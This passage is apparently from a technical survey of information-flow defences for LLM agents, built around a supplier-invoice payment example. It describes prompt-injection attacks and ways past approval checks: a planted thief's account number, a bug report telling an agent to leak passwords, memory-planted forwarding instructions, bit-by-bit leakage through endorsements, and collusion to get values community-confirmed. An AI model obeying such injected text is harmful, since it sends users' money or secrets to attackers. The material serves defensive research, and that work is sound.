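Endorsing a value labeled {U} changes its label to {E}, which means "trusted, but only because someone endorsed it". Generated code has no operation that removes the E mark, and anything the program computes from the value inherits it. In the example, the paragraph and the conversation that includes it both carry E. The new code runs in a context marked E, so every value it tries to endorse also gets the mark, and the program stops at the assertion.

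An ordinary `if` could not replace the assertion because the test's result would be labeled untrusted, so the branch would run in an untrusted context and the `endorse` inside it would do nothing. The scheme's drawback is that every tool that previously required trusted data now needs a rule for whether it also accepts data marked E.

The mark can also block reasonable plans. An agent might endorse the answer to "Is this an invoice?" and then, only if the answer is yes, endorse the account number. The branch depends on the first answer, which is marked E, so everything in the branch also carries E and the second endorsement fails. The plan would have to endorse both values before it branches.

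The authors have no theorem about what the mark achieves. One difficulty is that two programs can return the same results with the same labels even though only one of them lets an attacker decide whether an endorsement happens. A definition based only on final results cannot distinguish them.

### Endorsing from a fixed list

The second restricted form limits what the program may endorse. It accepts a value only if it appears on a list that the programmer fixed in advance:

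```
bounded_endorse(v):
    w = endorse(v)
    if w is on the fixed list:  return w
    otherwise:                  return v     # still untrusted
```

The wrapper endorses a copy of v before checking it, because a check on v itself would read untrusted data and the branch that follows would again run in an untrusted context. It returns the trusted copy only if the value is on the list. Otherwise, it returns the value with its old label, and a tool that requires trusted data will refuse it. Unlike the wrapper with the mark, this one never stops the program.

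If an endorsement accepts only values from a list of n, an attacker can control at most log₂ n bits of what it passes. For an agent that sorts incoming mail into 8 categories, the limit is 3 bits per endorsement. A malicious supplier can get an invoice filed as a complaint, but cannot add a category or insert text of its own.

The limit applies to a single endorsement. If the agent sorts 100 emails from the same attacker, the attacker can choose among 8¹⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ sequences of categories, which can carry up to 300 bits. An eight-digit account number takes fewer than 27 bits. If a plan extracted the number one digit at a time, with the ten digits as the list of options, the whole number could pass through eight harmless-looking endorsements. The mark E would not prevent this, since the program endorses each digit only once. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ n bound to future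 work.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of damage. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a single bit can steer a planner into a harmful branch. If the question is "Has the manager approved this invoice?", a false yes may cost the company the full amount.

### A budget for the whole task

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that adds up the bits over a whole task. It uses three models. The planner never reads untrusted text, a second model reads that text and answers the planner's questions about it, and a third writes the security policy from the user's request and other trusted inputs. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything they produce. Each answer that the planner may see has a price, which depends on how many answers were possible:

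| Question about untrusted text | Price in bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of k categories? | log₂ k |
| Which of n candidates, or none? | log₂ (n + 1) |
| How many, up to N? | log₂ (N + 1) |
| Free text, such as a summary | 0, but the planner cannot read it |

The monitor deducts these bits from an influence budget, β. A second budget, σ, covers replies that show only whether a query or tool call succeeded, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure. With β set to 40, the planner could learn the categories of 13 emails at 3 bits each, and the monitor would refuse to categorize the fourteenth. FIDES records how much information a single answer can carry but keeps no running total.

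The main theorem about the budgets is that an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action for the agent, if the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change what the agent does, although the hidden text that the agent passes along may still differ. The guarantee covers integrity but not confidentiality, the reverse of LLMbda's.

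Trident also avoids label creep in the planner, because the budget replaces the context label as a record of what the planner has learned. Spending bits on an answer does not make the underlying text trusted. In one test, the user asks the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay for the cheapest one that can arrive by a deadline. One offer contains a hidden note from an attacker that gives a different account number for the payment. The planner asks whether each offer can meet the deadline, using 1 bit per offer. It then asks which of six past transactions was with the chosen supplier, using log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and pays the account in that transaction. The bank's reply uses another 6 bits, for a total of 10.8. The attacker could have falsified the answers about the deadline or the transaction, but none of the questions had an account number as a possible answer.

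In practice the budgets have to be large. On a benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which let outside text decide part of the plan, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model. *Trident* suggests setting the budget high enough for 95% of successful runs without attacks, which gives 39 to 88 bits. Even 39 bits allow about 550 billion courses of action. Under attack, the agent completed 54% to 74% of these tasks. At most 4.8% of attacks succeeded even if the user approved every request, and none did if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The budgets in these tests were too high to affect the results, which *Trident* credits to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

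### Why an account number is harder than a category

The fixed list works well for sorting the supplier's email. The office can write down its categories in advance, and a wrong category does little harm as long as nobody makes a payment based on it. The list doesn't work for the account number, because any number could be the right one for a new supplier. The mark E doesn't help either, because a thief's account number passes the test as easily as the supplier's, since no one has endorsed either before.

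Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their own banking agent endorses account numbers and amounts from files. They consider this legitimate because the user has delegated the decision. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file has already chosen to trust the file's contents before the agent opens it.

This argument is convincing if the user wrote the file or has read it. It's weaker for the finance office, where an employee who says "pay the supplier's latest invoice" has delegated a payment. It is a stretch to say that they have also agreed to trust whatever account number arrives by email.

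A plan can at least limit what the number is used for. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes "bounded endorsement" for agents that operate ordinary screens with clicks and keystrokes. Before each action, and before it sees any untrusted content, the planner writes a short program that fixes which questions to ask about that content and where the answers may go. For example, a customer review may fill the description field of a product page but cannot make the agent type into the title field. Across 400 web tasks without attacks, this agent completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an agent with no protection. For the invoice, such a program could confine the number to the account field of one payment, but the number would still come from the sender.

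Seip and colleagues check the value itself. A component that has not seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, and a fixed rule compares the two. The rule is used instead of a model because text in the value could persuade a model to accept it. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value they chose accepted. In the finance office, the trusted source would be the supplier's contract. Trident's example of a caterer's invoice ignores the account number in the email altogether. The email only determines which of three vendors on file the agent looks up, and the payment goes to the account in that vendor's record.

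Both methods need an existing record that the attacker cannot change. They would stop the thief, but also a real supplier who has just changed banks.

### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo. Randori's planner first test-runs its code on made-up data, using tools that have no effect, to find errors before it receives any untrusted data. It then writes the final plan, including any `endorse`, and runs it on the simulated bank account. The agent used `endorse` without either restriction.

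The benchmark has 16 banking tasks and 9 attacks on each, for 144 combinations. Three repetitions on each of three models gave 1,296 attacked runs. The evaluation also included CaMeL on two of the models, with and without its policy checks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so its totals are smaller.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
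| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
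| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Without `endorse`, Randori completed six fewer runs with one model and five fewer with the other. The drop is small because only three of the 16 tasks involve reading a file and acting on it in a way that requires trusted data. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the totals alone would not prove much. But the label rules forbid those three tasks without an override, which explains the drop.

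CaMeL completed 37.5% of tasks with its checks on, about half of Randori's figure. Costa and colleagues saw a similar drop with GPT-4o, where label checks reduced the share of banking tasks completed by a plain tool-calling agent from 98.8% to 37.5%, and by FIDES from 65.0% to 52.5%. The Randori paper acknowledges that its policies are looser than CaMeL's, so endorsement alone does not explain Randori's lead. For example, Randori's payment-scheduling tool requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

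The security figures cannot show much about what label checks add, or what an override takes away, because an agent without the checks also does well. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would not contain, so writing the plan first is usually enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the plan could in principle carry out the attack. There, Randori let the attack through in 2 of 423 runs, and CaMeL with its checks off did so in 3 of 282.

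Both successful attacks on Randori were runs of the same combination with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to read a bill in a text file and pay it as instructed there, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner endorsed the file's contents, as the user's request implied it should. Without `endorse`, the payment tool would have refused the recipient, but it would also have refused the genuine bill. Garby and colleagues consider information-flow control unable to stop such attacks, and report that CaMeL's designers also excluded this case from the attacks they aimed to stop. Comparing the recipient with a payee on record could have caught the attack if the user had paid the genuine bill's sender before.

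## Approving a single tool call

A plan can authorize an override in advance only if its author knows what to check. If the supplier in the invoice example has changed banks, the new account number matches no record, and someone has to decide whether to approve the payment while the agent waits. Many agent frameworks therefore pause the tool call until someone approves or rejects it. The protection depends on what the approver sees and how much one approval permits.

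### Microsoft's policy for a channel message

Microsoft has published the code of a policy for posting messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. Before each call, a policy engine looks up the channel's members and subtracts everyone whom the message's label permits to read it. Sending the message would declassify it to anyone left over. In simplified form:

```
missing = channel members - permitted readers

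if the context is trusted:        allow
else if count(missing) == 0:      allow
else if count(missing) >= 0:      ask a person
else:                             deny
```

In a trusted context, the message goes out regardless of who is in the channel. No attacker's text has reached the agent's context, so an attacker can't have prompted the release. But nobody checks whether the release is wise, so an agent that had read only the ledger could post it to a channel full of contractors without asking anyone.

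This test also checks only the context, not the message. Suppose a quarantined model combines the supplier's email and the ledger into a summary, which the agent stores unread in a variable. The context stays trusted, so the policy lets the agent post the summary, even if a sentence in the email made the quarantined model include a competitor's rates. The type system of Myers and colleagues would reject this release because it requires both the data and the decision to release it to be trusted.

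In an untrusted context, the message still goes out if every member is allowed to read it. An attacker may have dictated the text, but it reveals nothing that the members aren't allowed to know.

If some channel members aren't allowed to read the data, the engine asks a person. The condition for asking is that the number of members without permission is at least zero, which is always true. The final "deny" therefore applies only if the engine can't determine which members lack permission, for example because the member lookup failed. If a hijacked agent tries to post the payroll to a channel with outsiders, the engine asks a person instead of refusing.

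Microsoft presents this policy as robust declassification, meaning that a prompt injection cannot trigger a release. That holds for automatic releases, at least for the decision to send. In an untrusted context, an injected instruction can still trigger a request for approval, and robustness then depends on the person who answers it.

### What the approver sees

The policy's question reads "Sending the message would declassify it to users with IDs", followed by the IDs. In Microsoft's example of a tool call, user IDs are 36-character strings, not names. The engine shows the question only when the context is untrusted, but the text leaves this out. From this text alone, the approver cannot tell an ordinary sharing decision from an attack in progress. Microsoft suggests that dialogs could highlight where untrusted data came from and who would newly receive the information.

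Microsoft also offers label checks in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the framework blocks a call that violates a policy. Developers can have it ask for approval instead, with a prompt that names the tool and the label that caused the violation. The documentation recommends blocking for production in low-trust environments, and approval for interactive use and testing. It lists "Approvals are coarse" among the current limitations, because the person approves or rejects the whole call without seeing the full labels behind it.

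In the documentation's example, a public bug report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The approver would see a prompt about the comment tool and the label "private". The same prompt would appear if the agent quoted a harmless line of private code, so the approver has to read the comment itself to distinguish the two cases.

An attacker may also influence what the approval prompt displays. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work but suggest building them around labels and records of origin, which attackers cannot alter. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that follows this idea, in a long-term memory system for agents. The prompt displays the exact value, the tool that will receive it and the user's original instruction. It also separates what the system itself recorded, such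 as the fact that the value came from a tool, from unverified claims, such as the name of the source.

### Four ways to limit an approval

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, has the narrowest rule for ordinary tool calls. An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a model, decides on one call with every argument filled in. The system uses up that ruling and runs the call in a single step. If the agent changes any argument, even one digit of an account number, it needs a new ruling. The ruling doesn't change the labels, so an untrusted context remains untrusted and the next blocked call needs its own ruling. Each authority also has a mandate, set when the company deploys the system, that limits which requirements it may waive.

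A PerMIT confirmation covers an exact value and a named tool, such as one account number and the payment tool. The system stores a trusted copy of the value, leaves the original untrusted, and lets the agent use the copy with that tool again without asking. The confirmation does not restrict which argument the value fills, what task or purpose it is used for, when it is used, or which other values are used with it.

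*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents in which a person can approve a single release of sensitive data. The release specifies the sending process, the destination, a fingerprint of the content, the versions and labels of the source files, and a deadline. If someone edits the ledger between the approval and the sending, the release is no longer valid. A release also cannot waive a tool's minimum integrity requirement. A person could use one to send the spending summary to the contractor, but not to make the supplier's account number trusted. Raising the integrity of data requires a separate administrative right, which the agent's standard memory tools cannot request.

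"Don't ask again" rules are much broader than approval of a single call. When an ordinary operation needs permission in Agent libOS, the person can choose to always allow it, always deny it or decide each time. Choosing "always allow" for an email tool after seeing one email would also approve later emails, whatever their recipient or content. An attacker only has to wait until someone has made that choice. Agent libOS limits the damage by checking destinations separately, so permission to use the email tool does not include permission to send confidential data to an outside address.

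| Approval | What it covers | Reusable? | Effect on labels | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA ruling | one call with all its arguments | no | none | when the call runs |
| Agent libOS release | one piece of content to one destination | no | none | on use or at the deadline |
| PerMIT confirmation | one value with one tool | yes | adds a trusted copy | no set end; the user can delete the copy |
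| "Don't ask again" rule | all future calls that match the rule | yes | none | when someone revokes it |

Single-use approvals are hard to handle when a call fails partway, such as when a payment request times out and nobody knows whether the bank acted on it. Agent libOS treats the approval as spent, does not retry automatically, and restores the approval only if it can establish that the call never started. APPA records a payment as made only when the tool reports success, so a rule against paying an invoice twice can fail after a timeout unless the bank recognizes duplicates or someone reconciles the records.

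Zhang's safety tests provide little evidence of the value of the approvals themselves. The full system passed all 33 scripted safety tasks, and none of the 119 effects was unauthorized. All 33 tasks were still safe with one of the approval checks removed, so other parts of the system must have prevented the harm in those tasks.

### APPA's guarantee and results

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call with an unmet requirement on its trust level or recipients can run only by using up rulings on that exact call. Those rulings don't authorize later calls. Even if an attacker controls everything the model reads and writes, such a call can run only if every unmet requirement falls within some authority's mandate.

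The proof assumes that the checking code is correct and that each tool's declared contract accurately states what the tool reads and requires. The contracts matter because some tools read and send data in a single call. One tool in APPA's tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it. Checking only the context label before the call would allow it, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. APPA therefore checks L ∧ d, which combines the current context label L with the contract's label d for the data the tool will read. If the recipient may not see the ledger, APPA blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

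The proof holds whether or not the authority decides well, so it does not guarantee good decisions. An attacker cannot forge a ruling but may be able to persuade an approver to issue one. The mandate limits the damage if that happens.

The team tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks with attacks on an agent's memory, goals and data, and the team's own Bench-Corp has 20 longer office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. In permissive versions without the protection, attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded 30.0% to 39.5% of the time. APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, depending on the model and on whether the prompt encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions.

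Kravchenko and colleagues set up two configurations of FIDES for comparison. These completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. The researchers caution that the policies they gave FIDES did not express several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the required order of steps. The comparison therefore reflects the policies at least as much as the two systems.

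When APPA blocks a call, it shows the agent which steps could unblock the call. The agent can also open a temporary branch of the conversation to read untrusted data, then return only a short answer in a fixed format. With one of the models, removing the suggested steps reduced completion on Bench-Corp to 35.0%, and removing the branches reduced it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case. A ruling is therefore one of several ways for the agent to proceed after a block. The team leaves the question of how people cope with many approval requests for future work.

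### PerMIT's guarantee and results

Like the earlier two-model designs, PerMIT has a protected model that plans and a quarantined reader that searches the untrusted memory. The protected model receives only handles, PerMIT's version of unopened variables. If the protected model passes a handle to a tool, the system shows the underlying value and asks for confirmation.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. The first, action integrity, is that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second concerns the agent's behavior in general. Take two runs in which the user types the same things and the models' random choices are the same, but the attacker has planted different text. Then

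same prompts and same answers ⟹ same behavior.

Planted text can therefore affect the agent only through what the approver sees and decides. The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems for the single-user case. The theorems assume that labels record the true source of data, stored values do not change, and the prompt displays values faithfully.

Action integrity also depends on the assumption that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. If the user clicks carelessly, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds for that payment. The same is true if a model answers the prompt incorrectly.

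Confirmation can also affect confidentiality. Once someone confirms a value for one tool, the protected model can read it and, under the default rules, write it into calls to less sensitive "data" tools. An optional stricter rule requires separate confirmation for those calls too.

The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction in the agent's memory. The instruction tells the agent to forward the user's message to the attacker when the user asks about a topic such as tax in a later session. No attacks succeeded when language models answered PerMIT's prompts. Even when the system accepted every request, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. Without defenses, the rate reached 80% for one of the same models. Most of the protection therefore came from keeping planted text away from the protected model.

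The zero is also weak evidence of how well the approving models would catch an attack, because in some cases the reader had already returned a clean value or refused, so the approver saw nothing harmful. The approving models rejected 8% to 32% of legitimate requests across the four main agent models. Prompts were also frequent, at about one per legitimate test.

### Approving data instead of calls

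Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia to prompt people less often, because people who face many prompts may stop reading them. They measure this with two metrics. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of human interventions in tasks that the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without asking anyone.

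Prudentia builds on FIDES and its unopened variables, but its planning model also sees the labels and each tool's policy, so it can avoid steps that would later require approval. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next. It then chooses between two options:

- It can ask the user to endorse the text. If the user agrees, the context stays trusted, and later calls that require a trusted context need no approval.
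- It can open the text without asking. The context becomes untrusted, and each later call that requires a trusted one needs its own approval.

Endorsement requires fewer approvals in cases like the email with ten jobs. Opening the text without asking makes sense if the agent only has to report what an email contains. The model chooses between the two before reading the text, so the text cannot influence the choice.

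The results below are for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The basic agent asks before every consequential action. Intervention counts are totals across the benchmark, averaged over five repetitions.

| Agent | Human interventions | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

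With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions and FIDES 36.8, while overall completion was similar, at 73.2% and 75.7%.

In WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, the agent must post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, with attacks hidden in the text. Prudentia needed no human interventions, and no attacks succeeded against it. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, and it needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task. But Prudentia could do these tasks without opening any untrusted text, so they don't test how it handles endorsements.

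The intervention counts leave out failed tasks, so they probably understate how often a user would have to intervene. Kolluri and colleagues report that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that violated the policy, and they expect a person to notice this and stop the agent. They also assume that people approve legitimate calls and stop injected ones, so the absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo depends partly on that assumption.

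Counting interventions also treats approving one call the same as endorsing a whole email, although endorsing an email can lead to a release of confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data. Once a user endorses an email, the context remains trusted, so the agent can send the ledger to a contractor without asking. Prudentia has no request for declassification, but a hidden instruction in an endorsed email could have the same effect as declassifying the data.

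### The invoice under APPA and PerMIT

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and the finance office uses APPA:

1. The agent reads the invoice, and its context becomes untrusted.
2. It proposes a payment with the new account number and the amount. APPA blocks the call because the payment tool requires a trusted context.
3. An accounts supervisor, whose mandate covers this requirement, reviews the complete payment. The number differs from the one in the contract, so the supervisor calls the supplier on a phone number already on file.
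4. The supervisor approves, and the agent makes the payment. This uses up the ruling.

The context is still untrusted afterwards, and sending the spending summary to the contractor needs another ruling. Next month's invoice also needs one, even if only the amount has changed.

PerMIT handles the same payment differently:

1. The invoice enters the agent's memory as untrusted text, which the protected model does not read.
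2. The protected model asks the reader for the account number and the amount, and receives two handles.
3. It passes the handles to the payment tool. The supervisor sees both values and makes the same phone call.
4. The supervisor accepts both. The agent makes the payment, and PerMIT stores trusted copies of the two values for use with the payment tool.

Next month, the agent can look up the stored account number and use it without asking, so only a new amount needs confirmation. This saves the supervisor work, but the account number and the amount should be approved together. Suppose the office has paid 48,000 to the supplier and 300 to a courier. PerMIT now holds two account numbers and two amounts, all confirmed for the payment tool. If the agent mixes them up and sends 48,000 to the courier, no prompt appears. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can combine separately approved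 values without anyone reviewing the combination. APPA would stop the payment if the numbers still came from the invoices, because its rulings never make those numbers trusted.

A confirmed number can also go out of date. If the supplier changes banks again, the old number remains valid in PerMIT until someone deletes it. Jiang and colleagues mention time limits only as a possible extension that their proofs do not cover.

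If the invoice came from a thief, the approval prompt in both systems would accurately show the thief's account number as the one the agent would pay. The supervisor would catch the theft only by making the phone call to check the number.

### Pooling confirmations across users

PerMIT can also share confirmations between users, so that not everyone has to check the same value. Once enough users have confirmed a shared value for a tool, the system marks it as community-confirmed, and later users can use it with that tool without a prompt. If one user rejects the value before then, the system suspends the process and puts the value to a panel of up to 31 users who come across it and have not yet judged it. The system clears the value after 20 acceptances or removes it after 12 rejections.

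Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that a harmful value becomes community-confirmed in one attempt. With a single catch rate q for all reviewers, it is

(1 − q)^(N−f) + P[Bin(k − s, 1 − q) ≥ m − s].

Here N is the number of confirmations required, f is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is how many of those can join a panel. The panel has k members, m of whom must accept. Bin(n, p) is the number of mistakes by n reviewers who each make one with probability p. The first term covers the case in which every honest reviewer misses the problem. The second covers the case in which someone objects but the panel clears the value anyway.

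In their example, N is 10, f is 2, s is 1, k is 31 and m is 20. A catch rate of 60% gives a limit of about 0.9%. The formula gives very different limits for other catch rates:

| Catch rate | Nobody objects | Panel clears the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.007% | 0.016% | 0.023% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

With these settings, the theorem applies only if the panel's catch rate is above about 37%. Requiring more confirmations reduces only the first term. In one comparison, raising N from 3 to 14 reduced the limit by a factor of 58, but the panel's part of the risk stayed the same.

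The theorem's catch rate is also hard to achieve. It must hold for the most error-prone group of honest users that the attacker can target, not just on average. Before a dispute, a user who closes the prompt without answering counts as having missed the problem.

The theorem holds even if reviewers do not judge independently, provided each still has the stated chance of rejecting a harmful value given all the earlier decisions. Reviewers who rely on the same model may fail this condition. If seven of them have accepted a bad account number because the model has a blind spot, the eighth will probably accept it too. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated mistakes raise the risk, and they recommend varying the models and users.

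Panel members also judge the value with their own next tool call in mind. A thief's account number may look harmless to a member who only wants to search for it. That member's acceptance still helps clear the number, and the process of confirming it for payments can then resume.

In five billion simulated attempts to get harmful values accepted, the success rates stayed below the theoretical limits. But the simulation assumed the reviewers' catch rates, so it tested only the voting rules. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of the 12 planted attacks became community-confirmed.

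If most confirmations are careless, pooling them can be worse than leaving each user to decide. Jiang and colleagues state that as the catch rate approaches zero, they can offer no guarantee for the community. Ten careless users could then turn off the prompt for every later user, including the supervisor who would have phoned the supplier.

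## The written reason and the log

When the supplier changed banks, the supervisor's approval was useful because the supervisor had phoned the supplier first. APPA's log would not show that call. In the log that Kravchenko and colleagues designed, a ruling looks the same whether the supervisor made the call or approved without checking. A written justification can record the difference if it states something another person can check.

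### What a record needs

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a test from financial auditing. A claim about an agent is auditable if someone has settled four things before looking at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the logs contain. The justification "needed for task" also fails, because it could accompany any request and states no fact that a record could contradict.

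Existing designs supply many of the fields this log needs. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that checks a tool call just before it runs. When CXI lets an untrusted value into a protected field, the permission records the value's type and origin, the one field it may fill, and which code released and validated it. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends logging who reviewed a request, when they received and answered it, what they decided, and why. An auditor would also want the reason split into a claim, the evidence for it, and whether anyone checked that evidence.

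Here is such a record for the invoice payment, beside one a busy approver might leave. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

| Field | Complete record | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | payments policy, version 3: a supervisor may approve an account that is not on file | |
| Exact value | account 73918405; amount 48,000 | |
| Source | invoice attached to the supplier's email of 2 March, with its fingerprint | |
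| Old label | untrusted; finance and supplier | |
| New label | trusted for this payment only; same readers | |
| Destination | account and amount fields of one payment | payment tool |
| Claim | this account belongs to the supplier, which is owed this amount | "needed for task" |
| Evidence | contract, version 2, with the old account and a phone number; purchase order; phone-system entry for a call to that number at 14:05 | |
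| Verification | the supplier read the new account number to the supervisor, who also matched the amount to the order | |
| Approver | accounts supervisor, 14:12 | accounts supervisor, 14:12 |
| Expiry | when the payment runs, or at 17:00 | |

The two records differ most in what they can answer months later.

| Later question | Complete record | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the money go to the approved account? | compare with the bank statement | no answer |
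| Where did the account number come from? | the email of 2 March | no answer |
| Why did the supervisor think it was genuine? | the supplier confirmed it by phone | no answer |
| Could an auditor show that the claim was false? | yes, by asking the supplier | there is no claim to test |
| May the agent use this approval next month? | no | unclear |
| Did the supervisor pay attention during the call? | no answer | no answer |
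| Did the agent make payments that nobody logged? | no answer | no answer |

A log can easily omit values and destinations. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for identifying AI agents has seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not its recipient or other arguments. A log that met this minimum could show that the supervisor approved a payment but not which account it was going to.

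The version of the contract matters because the office will presumably update it with the new account number. An auditor who opened the updated contract a year later would see matching numbers and might conclude that there had been nothing unusual to check.

### Whether anyone checked the evidence

An evidence field can name a contract that nobody opened. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that match up the columns of medical datasets. Their "Evidence Cards" tag each fact as observed, documented or inferred. One dataset had a column of diagnosis codes but no record of whether 0 or 1 meant schizophrenia. A model could guess, and the tag would mark its answer as inferred. In the invoice case, the new account number on the invoice is observed and the old one in the contract is documented, but the claim that the supplier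 has changed banks is only inferred until someone phones to check.

Asking a model to fill in a field doesn't ensure that it will. In one test, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues required two models to state, yes or no, whether they agreed with a proposed label. All 230 responses from each model were correctly formatted, but one model left out the answer 23 times and the other 77 times. The workflow sends such cases to a person instead of treating a missing answer as "no". Software can force a model to fill every field, but the researchers note that this cannot make the contents meaningful.

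The status of a claim can also disappear after someone has recorded it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that when agent components summarize or store information for one another, a claim often survives while the note that nobody has verified it is lost. Hu recommends carrying the status as structured data attached to the particular claim, and having whatever approves the action read it from there:

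```
claim:   account 73918405 belongs to the supplier
status:  unverified
```

A summarizer could then reword the claim without changing its status, and only the supervisor's check could change the status to "verified". A conclusion based on several claims could take the weakest of their statuses, just as combined data takes the lowest level of trust among its sources. Claims would need a status even when their source is named, because "according to the supplier" doesn't show whether anyone checked. Hu did not build or test a complete system of this kind.

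### The reason has its own label

A reason is data, so it takes the context label of whoever or whatever wrote it. If the agent has read the invoice and the ledger, any reason it writes is untrusted and readable only by finance staff.

The integrity half of that label threatens robustness, because an approver who relies on the agent's explanation opens a path from the attacker to the decision:

invoice → reason → decision

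The invoice can influence the approver through the written reason even if that reason is true. One can break this path by giving the approver something other than the reason to decide on, or by keeping the invoice away from whoever writes the reason.

The program that tracks the labels can break the second arrow by filling in the factual fields itself, since it already knows the value, its source, both labels and the destination. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built an approval screen on this principle in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A trusted monitor records what the agent does and never uses the agent's own description. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and one sentence on its combined effect with earlier steps, linked to the events that support it.

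They tested the screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom decided on six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| arguments, original restriction and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

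Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts. Whether organizing the facts helped further is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the data are compatible with a range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The sentence about the effect also has to be accurate. In a separate test of 120 unsafe cases, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported six as unknown. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice one.

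Writing the reason in a trusted context keeps the invoice from influencing it. The employee can write it, or a model can write it before reading the invoice. A model that has not read the invoice cannot explain why a particular account number is acceptable, but it can state the condition for payment in advance: "Pay the account on the invoice if the supplier confirms it on the phone number in the contract." The monitor later adds the account number, and the supervisor adds the result of the call. The sender of the invoice then controls only the account number, which the record marks as untrusted.

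If the agent must explain itself after reading the invoice, the system can record its explanation as a labeled quotation. CXI treats free-text rationales this way, as data that give no authority to the values they describe. Santos-Grueiro adds that quoted text becomes untrusted again whenever another agent reads it. An agent that reviews last month's log for mistakes is therefore reading outsiders' text, and its context label should reflect that.

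AWS applies this caution only partly. It says that fixed rules should make the final decision about how risky a request is, and that a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request must not. But it recommends showing reviewers the agent's chain of reasoning without mentioning that the same content may have shaped that reasoning.

### Secrets in the reason

The confidentiality half of the label restricts who may read the log. If R is the set of people allowed to read the reason, then

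readers of the log ⊆ R.

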